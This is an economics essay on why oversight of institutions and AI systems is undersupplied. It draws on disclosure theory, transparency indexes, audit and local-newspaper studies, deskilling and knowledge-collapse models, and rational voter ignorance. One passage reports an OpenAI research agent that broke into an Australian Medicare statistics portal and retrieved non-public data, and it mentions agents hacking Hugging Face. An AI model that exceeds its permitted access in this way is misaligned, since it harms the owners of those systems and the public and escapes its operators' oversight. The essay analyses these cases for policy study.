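Suppose four developers sell systems worth $100, $70, $40 and $10 to a buyer who can't tell them apart. If all four stay silent, the buyer will pay the average, $55, so the developers of the best two systems gain by proving what theirs are worth. The buyer then expects the remaining two systems to be worth $25 on average, so the developer of the $40 system discloses as well. Only the developer of the $10 system stays silent, and the buyer now knows that its system is the worst.

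This chain of disclosures works only if disclosure is cheap and buyers can recognise false claims. Buyers must also know that the developer has the information, notice that it is missing and care enough to pay less. Suppose each disclosure costs $20 in auditors' fees and lost trade secrets. The best two developers still disclose. But the $40 developer would be left with $20 if it disclosed and gets $25 if it stays silent, so two of the four say nothing. Legal risk raises the cost further, especially for developers with something to hide.

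Even if every developer disclosed, the argument would apply only to information that buyers care about. In the earlier example, customers might demand proof that a code change works, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers whose data might leak.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were particularly secretive about their training data. The two averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones and scored four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The changes in criteria may also account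 for part of Meta's drop from 60 to 31.

The spread between companies is more informative than the fall. According to Stanford University (2025), the best performers scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15, with IBM on top. If silence hurt companies as much as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires, nearly all of them should score close to the top. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The version of the argument with costly disclosure fits the scores better, because it predicts that only some companies will disclose. But the index measures how much companies publish, not how good their systems are, so it can't show whether companies that publish less have worse systems or whether buyers think they do.

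Outsiders may not know that there is anything to disclose, as a case from Australia suggests. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security team first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency that it had found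 no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first eight weeks, then chose not to disclose it for another four. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have spoken up much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Australian officials could not have read OpenAI's silence as a bad sign, because they didn't know there was anything to disclose.

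The case doesn't entirely contradict the disclosure argument, because OpenAI did come forward and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents, after news that its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. Once people knew about one attack, further silence may have looked riskier. Disclosure also had drawbacks. OpenAI had to apologise in public, and the Australian government is considering whether the breach was illegal and whether to make reporting compulsory. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting requirement, which would at least spare it from being the only developer to come forward.

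Looking for incidents is expensive too. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. A developer that doesn't look has nothing to report, and outsiders who can't see how thoroughly it searched can't tell whether it had no incidents or failed to find them. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search was thorough.

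Market pressure would have been weak even if the Australian government had suspected a breach. The breach affected Services Australia as the owner of a website, not as a customer, and website owners can't punish a developer's silence by paying less for its products.

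## What outside scrutiny is worth and who collects the benefit

The argument that AI oversight is undersupplied depends on society gaining more from it than the people who provide it do. Economists have come closest to measuring such a gap in older kinds of scrutiny, mainly government audits and newspapers.

### Audits and village meetings in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were each about to surface a dirt road. A national programme funded the roads through a World Bank loan, and a typical grant of about $8,800 exceeded the average village's annual budget. Officials could steal by billing for gravel that never arrived or for the labour of villagers who had worked unpaid.

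The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. In a random half of subdistricts, villages were told before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their road and read its findings aloud at an open village meeting. In a separate random draw, a third of the villages each received several hundred written invitations to the meetings where the project team accounted for its spending. Another third received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached.

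To estimate how much money was missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and calculated roughly how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained, while surveyors established local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Four test roads, built without theft, showed how much material disappears in normal construction.

About 27.7% of spending was missing in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it. The size of this difference is uncertain, and one version of the analysis puts it at only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Money still went missing even when an audit was certain, probably because the auditors seldom found proof of theft. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and improper tendering, and prosecutions were rare. Audits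 had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Some officials also seem to have switched to favours that the auditors didn't examine, since relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages.

The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by only two or three points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing materials did not fall.

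Free-riding would explain the difference. A labourer who recovers $10 in unpaid wages keeps $10. Olken estimates that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road, so a villager who exposes the theft of $10 worth of gravel saves the village about $34. If that benefit is spread evenly over some 2,500 adults, the villager's own share is little more than a cent, which is hardly worth a quarrel with the village head.

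Villagers might instead have found missing wages easier to spot. Olken doubts this, because villagers he surveyed suspected more corruption where materials were overpriced but not where wages were missing. The invitations also reduced missing wages by less where more of the workers came from outside the village and so couldn't attend. Neither finding is conclusive, and free-riding was not the only obstacle. The comment forms reduced missing spending when schools distributed them but not when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to the project's supporters.

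An audit cost $335, or about $500 once Olken adds the economic cost of raising taxes to fund it and the time villagers spent at meetings. Villagers gained $1,213, mostly from a longer-lasting road, and corrupt officials lost $468. Counting the officials' loss like anyone else's leaves a net gain of about $245 per village, or roughly $1.50 of benefit for each dollar of cost. The calculation relies on assumptions about how quickly thin roads wear out and covers only one round of audits. Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors who keep coming back.

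### Publishing audits before an election

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began picking municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors stayed for about ten days, and the government then posted a summary online and sent it to the media. One town in Bahia had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and the contractor gave the mayor and his family an apartment.

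The lottery let Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), separate the effect of publishing corruption from the effect of corruption itself. They compared 205 first-term mayors whose audits came out before the October 2004 election with 168 whose audits came out afterwards. On average, the first group was 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference that could be due to chance.

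The average combines the effects of good and bad audit reports. About 53% of mayors won reelection when auditors had reported no corruption before the vote, compared with about 20% when they had reported three violations. Among mayors whose audits came out too late for voters to see, the rate stayed near 40% however corrupt they were. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation reported before the election lowered a mayor's chance of reelection by seven percentage points. That estimate excludes the 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them reduces it to 3.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, but the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely.

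Local radio seems to have mattered a great deal. In a municipality with one AM station, a report of three violations cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, and a clean report raised it by 17. Without a station, three violations lowered it by only about four points. The lottery didn't decide which places had radio, so something else about them could explain the difference, though it remained after adjustments for income, literacy, population density and other factors. If radio was the cause, much of the audits' effect depended on broadcasters, and only 27% of the municipalities had a station.

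### Newspapers and the reforms that follow a story

Newspapers do a similar job without a government budget. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton estimates what society gains from investigative reporting. He told the American Press Institute that a dollar spent on an investigative story can bring more than $100 in benefits. He follows the reforms that a story prompts and values their results with figures from cost-benefit analysis, such as the value of a statistical life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

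Hamilton's article in Nieman Reports describes a *Washington Post* investigation that began when a database specialist noticed that an FBI homicide report had no figures on justifiable killings by police. Reporters sought the data and found that police in Washington, D.C. shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. The resulting series led to major changes in the police department, which Hamilton credits with saving lives.

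A successful story can return a hundred times its cost, and the *Post*'s series won a Pulitzer Prize. But investigations that lead nowhere also cost money. If one in 20 returned $100 per dollar and the rest returned nothing, the average would be $5 per dollar. Some reforms might also have happened without the story. Olken's $1.50 is much smaller but easier to trust as an average, because it includes the villages where the audit changed nothing.

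A newspaper can't collect most of this benefit because, as Hamilton points out, it reaches people who may never subscribe. He concludes that the market underprovides such reporting. But he also argues, according to Poynter (2016), that the best investigations help a news organisation stand out from its competitors, so part of the benefit returns as business. A story that yields $100 of benefit per dollar spent pays for itself if the newspaper recovers 1% of that benefit, while a story that yields $5 per dollar requires it to recover 20%. The shortfall may therefore be worst for routine checking, which has a decent social return but produces no story striking enough to attract subscribers.

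### What happens when the paper closes

Routine checking is probably much of what a town loses when its newspaper closes. In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a closure. They put the cost at about $650,000 per bond issue, which equals the extra interest on $65 million borrowed for ten years at a rate 0.1 percentage points higher.

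In the 2018 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues report that investors demanded about ten basis points more yield on revenue bonds, which cities repay from the income of particular projects and which give officials more scope for misuse. This fits the idea that investors worry about projects nobody is watching. Closures were also associated with higher government wages and deficits, and with more frequent use of two expensive practices: advance refunding, in which a city replaces its bonds before it can redeem them, and negotiated sale, in which it picks an underwriter without competitive bidding.

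Economic decline might cost a town both its newspaper and its good credit. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing counties that lost a paper with neighbouring counties in a similar economic position, where borrowing costs did not rise in the same way. According to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, they also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Craigslist closed papers for reasons unrelated to how well the local council managed its money, so a rise in borrowing costs after it arrived suggests that the closures caused the rise. This test would be unreliable if Craigslist arrived earlier in places whose finances were already changing, but the two comparisons together make it unlikely that decline explains the whole effect.

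Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for local journalism, uses these results to estimate $1.1 billion in extra borrowing costs. This figure does not measure the loss to society, because the extra interest that taxpayers pay goes to bondholders. The loss to society is the waste that investors fear, which may be larger or smaller than the interest.

Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied what happens when a newspaper survives but covers its representative less. A paper has good reason to cover a representative if nearly all its readers live in that representative's district. If its readers are spread evenly over five districts, news about any one representative interests only a fifth of them. Redistricting changes how closely a paper's readership matches a district without changing the town or the paper, so Snyder and Strömberg used it to isolate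 the effect of coverage.

Voters in places with less coverage were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Their representatives were less likely to appear as witnesses at congressional hearings or to vote against their party. Federal spending was also lower in those places. This is persuasive evidence that coverage changes what politicians do, but federal money that goes to one district may come at the expense of another, so the local benefit could overstate the benefit to the country.

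### Who could have recovered the cost

The studies differ in who paid and in how much of the benefit the payer could hope to get back.

| Study | Who paid | Who benefited | What the payer could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olken | The road programme | Villagers | Nothing in cash, since villages kept any money saved |
| Ferraz and Finan | The federal government | Voters and honest mayors | Less theft from later grants, if audits deterred it |
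| Hamilton | The newspaper | Residents, including non-subscribers | Some extra readers and reputation |
| Gao and colleagues | The newspaper | Local taxpayers | None of the interest saved |
| Snyder and Strömberg | The newspaper | The district's residents | More sales where its readers share a representative |

None of the studies measures the payer's share directly. Olken's figures come closest to showing what would happen if the beneficiaries had to pay for the audit themselves. The audit cost $335 and brought villagers $1,213, so the village as a whole would have gained from buying it. But each adult's equal share of that benefit was about 49 cents, so nobody would have bought it alone. The programme paid for it because its purpose was to build roads for other people.

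Bond investors had much more at stake than any villager and could have hired someone to watch the councils they lent to, but when local newspapers closed, they charged higher interest instead. According to Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs*, online media did not adequately replace local papers, which mattered most in states with poor governance. Strömberg's *Media Coverage and Political Accountability* reviews the theory behind such results and argues that public broadcasting may correct the undersupply of news.

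### How far this carries over to AI

Olken's engineers could dig up the road, so they didn't depend on the village's accounts. For an AI lending system, the closest equivalent to the road is its logs, which the bank controls. The victims may also not notice the harm. A creditworthy applicant who is wrongly refused sees an ordinary refusal, and the error shows up only when somebody compares thousands of cases. Outside scrutiny would then cost more than it did in Java, but it might also be worth more, since nobody else would notice the harm. The studies can't show which effect is larger. Cheaper analysis could help small newsrooms and watchdogs compare those cases, but only if they can get the records.

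Audits may also deter less in AI. In Olken's experiment, villages that the agency audited both during and after construction had no less missing money than those it audited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit produced most of the effect. But those officials knew they were stealing. OpenAI apparently didn't know for eight weeks that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and the threat of an audit could not have made it stop something it hadn't noticed. An audit could still push an operator to search its own records sooner, which would make scrutiny of AI work more like a safety inspection than a check for fraud.

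A published audit of an AI system may have less effect than one of a mayor, unless a regulator or court acts on it. Brazilian mayors had to face voters, and Javanese village heads responded most to audits when an election was near. AI operators don't stand for election, and the people they harm may not be their customers.

The result for missing wages is probably the easiest to apply to AI. Many of the labourers had worked unpaid without knowing that the project was billing for their time, and opening the accounts to them gave them a private reason to object. A loan applicant who learns that an AI system rejected her, and why, has a similar reason to challenge the decision. She has much less reason to find out whether the system treats her whole neighbourhood unfairly.

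## How ordinary work produces oversight and what automation removes

A bank pays a loan officer to decide on applications, but her work produces more than decisions. She notices that the scoring form miscounts seasonal income. She remembers why the bank stopped lending on a certain kind of property, and a junior colleague learns the job by watching her. If a manager told her to turn down everyone from one housing estate, she could refuse or go to the regulator. These are *by-products*, useful results of an activity that are not its purpose. Economists call it *joint production* when one activity produces several outputs.

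Much of society's oversight capacity is a by-product of ordinary work. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments are restrained because officials and soldiers might refuse to comply, and these people provide that restraint as part of jobs they took for other reasons. This joint production avoids the free-rider problem because the wage for the main job also pays for the oversight.

An AI system can take over the officer's decisions without producing her by-products. Suppose the officer costs the bank $70,000 a year and the AI system costs $20,000. Her by-products are worth $10,000 to the bank and $60,000 to applicants, other banks and the public. By switching, the bank saves $50,000, loses $10,000 of by-products and comes out $40,000 ahead. Counting everyone, the switch saves $50,000 but loses $70,000 of by-products. If somebody could supply the same by-products separately for $30,000,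 the best arrangement would be to automate and buy them, at a total cost of $50,000. But the bank would pay at most $10,000 of the $30,000. Automation can therefore be worthwhile and still leave too little oversight, because the by-products that came free with the job now need separate funding.

The bank may not want all the by-products back. It has good reason to replace the officer's eye for errors in the form, since those errors cost it money, but an employee who refuses improper orders is a nuisance to the manager who gives them. An AI system also has by-products, such as a log of every decision. Someone reading that log could find a pattern of unfair refusals that no single officer would have seen, although the bank decides who gets to read it.

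### Learning for oneself and for others

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) apply the logic of joint production to learning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

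An engineer who tracks down a rare software bug to repair her own system also learns something that other engineers could use. Her contribution to shared knowledge is tiny, and others get nearly all the benefit, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

Let X be the precision of public knowledge, meaning how accurately people know the facts that matter to everyone. From one period to the next it changes according to

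1/X′ = 1/(X + a) + s

X is this period's precision, X′ is next period's, a is the precision that everyone's effort adds, and s is drift, which makes old knowledge less useful as new diseases or financial products appear. Suppose X is 1 and s is 0.1. If a is 1, X rises to 1.67. If a is only 0.05, X falls to 0.95. People have to add about 0.11 each period to keep X at 1.

Each person increases their effort, e, until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

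k × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

The left side is the private benefit of a little more effort. G(X) is the chance of getting the general part of the decision right, and k is a constant. Y is how precisely the person knows their own case, partly from their own effort and partly from AI. The term g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve their chance of getting the case-specific part right, and it shrinks as Y grows. The right side is the cost of a little more effort, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply that cost rises.

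AI that gives accurate personal advice makes people's own effort less worthwhile. They are right to cut back, since they get good advice without the work. But they also add less to public knowledge, which eventually shrinks, and that makes effort even less worthwhile.

### When public knowledge collapses

This loop doesn't always end in collapse. If effort a stayed at 0.05, knowledge X would settle at about 0.68. X can fall to zero only if effort keeps shrinking as knowledge does. A smaller stock of knowledge also takes less effort to maintain, and near zero the effort required falls with the square of X. Whether knowledge collapses therefore depends on whether people's effort falls faster than the effort required.

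The answer depends on the *elasticity* of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(α − 1). Suppose that public knowledge is already scarce and then drops to a hundredth of its level:

| | α = 2 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of effort | 1 | 5 |
| Effort people now make, relative to before | 1/10 | 1/100,000 |
| Effort needed to hold knowledge at the new level | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 |
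| What happens next | Knowledge recovers | Knowledge keeps falling |

When the elasticity is above 4 (the value at α = 1.25), a society can end up with either plentiful public knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting stock a society needs to avoid ending up with none. Beyond a critical level of accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

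When the elasticity is below 4, public knowledge doesn't get trapped at zero, but more accurate AI still lowers the level at which it settles. Acemoglu and colleagues show, under a mild technical condition, that welfare rises with AI's accuracy only up to a point and then declines. People contribute too little to public knowledge even without AI, and better personal advice from AI makes this worse.

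Acemoglu and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to share what people learn more widely, which always raises welfare in their model because the same effort informs more people. The second is for a regulator to suppress AI's recommendations until knowledge recovers and then cap their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer has a reason to degrade its own product and that countries would struggle to agree on a cap. Limits within a single sector are more realistic, since some professions already restrict how people give advice, but wider sharing looks much more promising.

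### Losing the people who can check

General knowledge helps people oversee AI as well as make their own decisions. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary paper, calls society's capacity for verification a public good because everyone benefits from living among people who can scrutinise AI's output, train their successors and correct errors in shared knowledge. In Meng's model, people maintain their unaided skill by working through problems themselves or practising deliberately, and they lose some of it every period. When they hand a task to AI, they consider how the lost practice will harm them later, but not how it will harm others. As a result, people in the model rely on AI more than is best for society.

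The proof assumes that society values these skills more than their owners do, so it can't show how large the gap is. Meng describes the size of the long-run loss as an open question.

In Meng's model of quiet periods, people judge the risk of AI failure by how often they have seen one. If they start at 30% and lower their estimate by a tenth of its value each quiet year, they will put the risk at about 10% after ten years. Meanwhile they hand over more work, lose skill and become more exposed to the failure they have stopped expecting. Meng concedes that people who understood the whole process wouldn't necessarily relax, so the prediction applies to those who learn only from visible failures. Reviewers similarly stop looking when errors are rare, but the effect in Meng's model is harder to reverse. A company can restore a reviewer's attention by planting errors, whereas lost skill takes time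 to rebuild.

Meng also predicts that the most skilled people may lose skill fastest, because they get the most out of AI and so hand over the most work. This argument holds only if AI helps skilled people more than unskilled ones. But in a study of customer-support agents that Kallel and El Louadi cite, the less experienced agents gained the most. In jobs like theirs, the people who still need to learn may rely on AI most.

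Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Juniors learn to recognise bad work by doing routine tasks alongside experts, and firms stop giving them those tasks once AI does them more cheaply. Their equation for the growth of a person's experience, S, is

growth of S = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1 − γ) − d × S

E is time spent on formal education, W on routine work, and P on practice in simulations. The term σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a simulation resembles the real job, and γ measures how much theory matters relative to practice. Experience fades at the rate d, and δ is a constant.

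Suppose theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5). If automation cuts a junior's routine work from 32 hours a week to 8, their experience eventually settles at half of what it would have been. If they spend the other 24 hours in simulations that teach half as much per hour as the real job, it settles at about 79%. With no practice, extra education doesn't help, because theory and practice are multiplied together.

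Catalini and colleagues are optimistic that AI will make good simulations possible, but someone has to pay for them. Juniors doing routine work earned a wage while producing something the firm could sell. Simulated practice only improves the junior's skills, and the junior may then leave for a competitor, so a firm has less reason to fund the training than the industry as a whole does.

When experts correct an AI system's output, they may be producing training data for the system that replaces them, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Experts as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each has reason to sell them because someone else will if they don't. The systems preserve this expertise, but their owners can keep it private, and outsiders who want to check the systems may find fewer experts to hire.

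### Evidence from clinics and websites

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the comparison was not randomised, and the patients, the season or an existing trend could have contributed.

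According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, rose from 0.22 to 0.28. Combined with the detection rates, these averages imply that doctors found roughly six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, so they may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

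AI could have a different effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors and relied on past records. A system that points out growths may teach beginners to see them, while experienced doctors stop practising a skill they already have. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, designed a prospective trial to examine both effects in doctors with different levels of experience. Deciding in advance what to measure makes a study less vulnerable to some of the problems in the Polish comparison.

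The Polish result is a warning for oversight because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided may also be worse at noticing what the AI missed, though the study didn't measure that directly. A doctor working with AI may still find more adenomas overall while losing some unaided skill, and patients would then be better off until the system failed.

Evidence about shared knowledge comes mainly from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. People ask questions there to fix their own code, and the searchable archive is a by-product. Kallel and El Louadi report a study that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They add that the decline has continued. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar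 pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on topics that ChatGPT handles well.

Kallel and El Louadi caution that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis rather than stopped. This may make little difference to the programmers involved, but for everyone else it turns a public good into something its holder can withhold, so the move could still leave society short of public knowledge. A more serious difficulty is that the number of questions is a crude measure of knowledge. If the archive had already answered most of the missing questions, little was lost.

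### Reasons the loss may be smaller

The collapse result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. A threshold of 4 is demanding, since at that elasticity halving the reward for learning would cut effort to a sixteenth. Kallel and El Louadi argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers won't abandon their training because a machine answers well, since licences, liability, reputation and pride in the work also keep them learning. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that professional standards such as years of compulsory medical training make effort less elastic. Meng likewise recommends professional exams that candidates take without AI.

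These safeguards protect private skill better than public contributions. A licence requires an engineer to be competent, but it doesn't usually require her to publish what she learned from a bug, and publishing may be the first thing she drops. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of the model. If halving effort cuts the public contribution to a quarter, the elasticity needed for a collapse trap falls from 4 to 2, which makes collapse easier but still far from certain.

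Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out older experts. In Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*

The missing figure is the grandmother described in evolutionary anthropology, who is past having children and passes on what she knows. Senior practitioners play a similar part in medicine, law and engineering. They teach because their apprentices, their reputation or their profession depend on it, so AI that gives learners better personal advice doesn't remove their reason to teach.

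Acemoglu and colleagues themselves prove that any steady inflow of knowledge that doesn't depend on learners' effort keeps X from falling to zero, which supports Robbins on one point. With s at 0.1, an inflow of 0.05 per period would keep X at about 0.68 even if learners contributed nothing, but an inflow of 0.005 would keep it at only about 0.22. The inflow may also shrink, because today's senior experts learned on routine work that firms may no longer give to juniors.

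New tasks may also create new overseers. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people could use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and share what they find, which might even increase public knowledge. They also expect the ability to frame problems and judge a machine's output to survive better than the recall of facts. The model can't represent this shift because it has a single stock of general knowledge. AI may also add to that stock directly, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew, but much more slowly than the volume of code.

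History gives another reason for doubt. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and Kallel and El Louadi note that people raised similar alarms about printing and the internet. They think the new prediction is less likely to come true because these earlier ones failed. But they also see a difference, because writing stored the results of reasoning, while AI agents can do the reasoning itself.

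Kallel and El Louadi propose ways to find out who is right. Researchers could compare firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and measure how much their staff contribute to public archives, counting separately those who contribute less and those who stop. They would also have to track whether the contributions had moved elsewhere. The sharpest test would be to check whether AI's advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped adding to public knowledge, as it eventually should if the collapse model is right. Nobody has yet documented such a decline across a whole society.

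## Why citizens learn little about the institutions that govern them

Most citizens don't work in the ministries, regulators and benefits offices that govern them, so they have to learn about these institutions in their own time. Yet they elect the people in charge, and politicians have little reason to fix a fault that no voter knows about. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Anthony Downs (1957) argued that it is rational for most citizens not to become informed, even though most might be much better off if everyone did.

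### Downs's argument

Downs assumes that people seek information only while the next piece is worth more to them than the time needed to find and understand it. Political information helps a voter get the government she wants only if it improves her vote and her vote changes the result. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so even a small effort to learn is not worth making. Staying uninformed for this reason is called *rational ignorance*.

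People still pick up some information without trying, for example from friends or the car radio. Downs counts this as free and claims only that most people won't seek more. He makes exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government.

If most voters knew which policies served them, a government would have to adopt those policies or lose office. Everyone in the majority would benefit, including those who had learned nothing. Downs cites Samuelson's 1954 paper and treats an informed electorate as a public good, which makes learning "collectively rational, but individually irrational". A state can tax people to pay for defence, but it can't easily force them to be well informed. People disagree about what each citizen should know, it would be hard to measure, and people would resent the intrusion. Downs notes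 that the most any democracy has done is require young people to take courses in subjects such as civics and history.

Downs also explains why producers tend to know more than consumers about the policies that affect them. People usually earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on hundreds of things. A tariff that adds $2 to the price of a saucepan matters a lot to a saucepan maker, who will study it and lobby for it, while buyers have no reason to find out it exists.

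### The odds of casting the deciding vote

If 1,000,001 people vote, one of them decides the result only if the other 1,000,000 split evenly. Suppose there are 2n other voters and each of them chooses option A with probability p. The chance of a tie is then approximately

P ≈ (4p(1 − p))ⁿ / √(πn)

With n = 500,000 and p = 0.5, P is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. If p is 0.51 instead, P falls by a factor of about e²⁰⁰, to roughly 10⁻⁹⁰. If the better option is worth $1,000 to a voter who would otherwise guess, learning which one it is raises her chance of voting correctly from a half to one, so it is worth $500 multiplied by P. That is about 40 cents when p is 0.5 and effectively nothing when p is 0.51.

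The second figure is so small only because the example treats 0.51 as known, which makes the result almost certain before anyone votes. Real voters are unsure how others will vote. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) discusses a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, unless an election is a foregone conclusion, a voter's chance of being decisive can't be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. The proof assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. If our voter thinks A's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%, her chance of deciding the result is about 1 in 100,000.

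Estimates for American presidential elections are much lower, partly because far more people vote. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 election was 1 in 60 million on average and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most. Gelman (2016) estimated the chance at 1 in a million for voters in New Hampshire and Colorado in that year's election.

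If our voter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, learning is worth half a cent to her. But if the better option is worth $1,000 to every voter, her learning is worth about $5,000 to all of them together. Ord uses similar reasoning to argue that voting can be worth the effort, since elections in which one vote is less likely to be decisive also affect more people. So a voter who cares about strangers may have good reason to learn, even though her own gain is too small to justify it.

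Private incentives to learn also differ between voters. *Information Acquisition, Ideology and Turnout* (2006) argues that they are strongest for people with a moderate preference for one party, because people with no preference see little value in voting and strong partisans do not expect the news to change their minds much.

### How poorly informed voters can choose well

Even if every voter knows very little, the electorate as a whole may still choose well. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, supposes that one of two options is better for most voters but nobody knows which. Each voter can buy information that is right with probability ½ + x, at a cost C(x). She chooses x so that

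C′(x) = r × P

The left side is the cost of a little more accuracy. On the right, r is what a voter gains if the better option wins, and P is the chance that her vote decides the outcome. As the electorate grows, P shrinks and each voter learns less. But errors also cancel out better in larger groups, so the majority's reliability depends on which of these effects grows faster.

The answer depends on how much effort it takes to get the first bit of information. Martinelli shows that the majority's chance of choosing correctly approaches 100% if C′(0) = 0 and C″(0) = 0, meaning that the first bit takes almost no effort and the effort needed for each further bit rises very slowly at first. The following table shows how often the majority chooses wrongly when r is 1 and all voters want the better option.

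| Cost of accuracy | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ (both conditions hold) | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| x² (only the first holds) | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| x + x² (neither holds) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the average voter is right 58.2% of the time when there are 101 voters and only 53.2% when there are 1,001. Her advantage over guessing shrinks by a factor of about 2.5, but the random scatter in the vote share shrinks by about 3.1, so the majority is more likely to be right. In the last row, learning even a little takes more effort than it is worth, so nobody learns anything and the election is no better than a coin toss.

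Martinelli thinks the conditions for at least partial success are fairly undemanding, since following politics a little takes hardly any effort. But the result depends on voters making independent mistakes, because a thousand people who believe the same false article are no more reliable than one. Voters in the model also invest too little in information when only the first condition holds, so the free-rider problem remains even though the electorate does better than Downs expected. Researchers have tested related models on laboratory committees that buy information, but a committee member is much more likely to decide the outcome than a voter in a large election.

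### Expecting others to be uninformed

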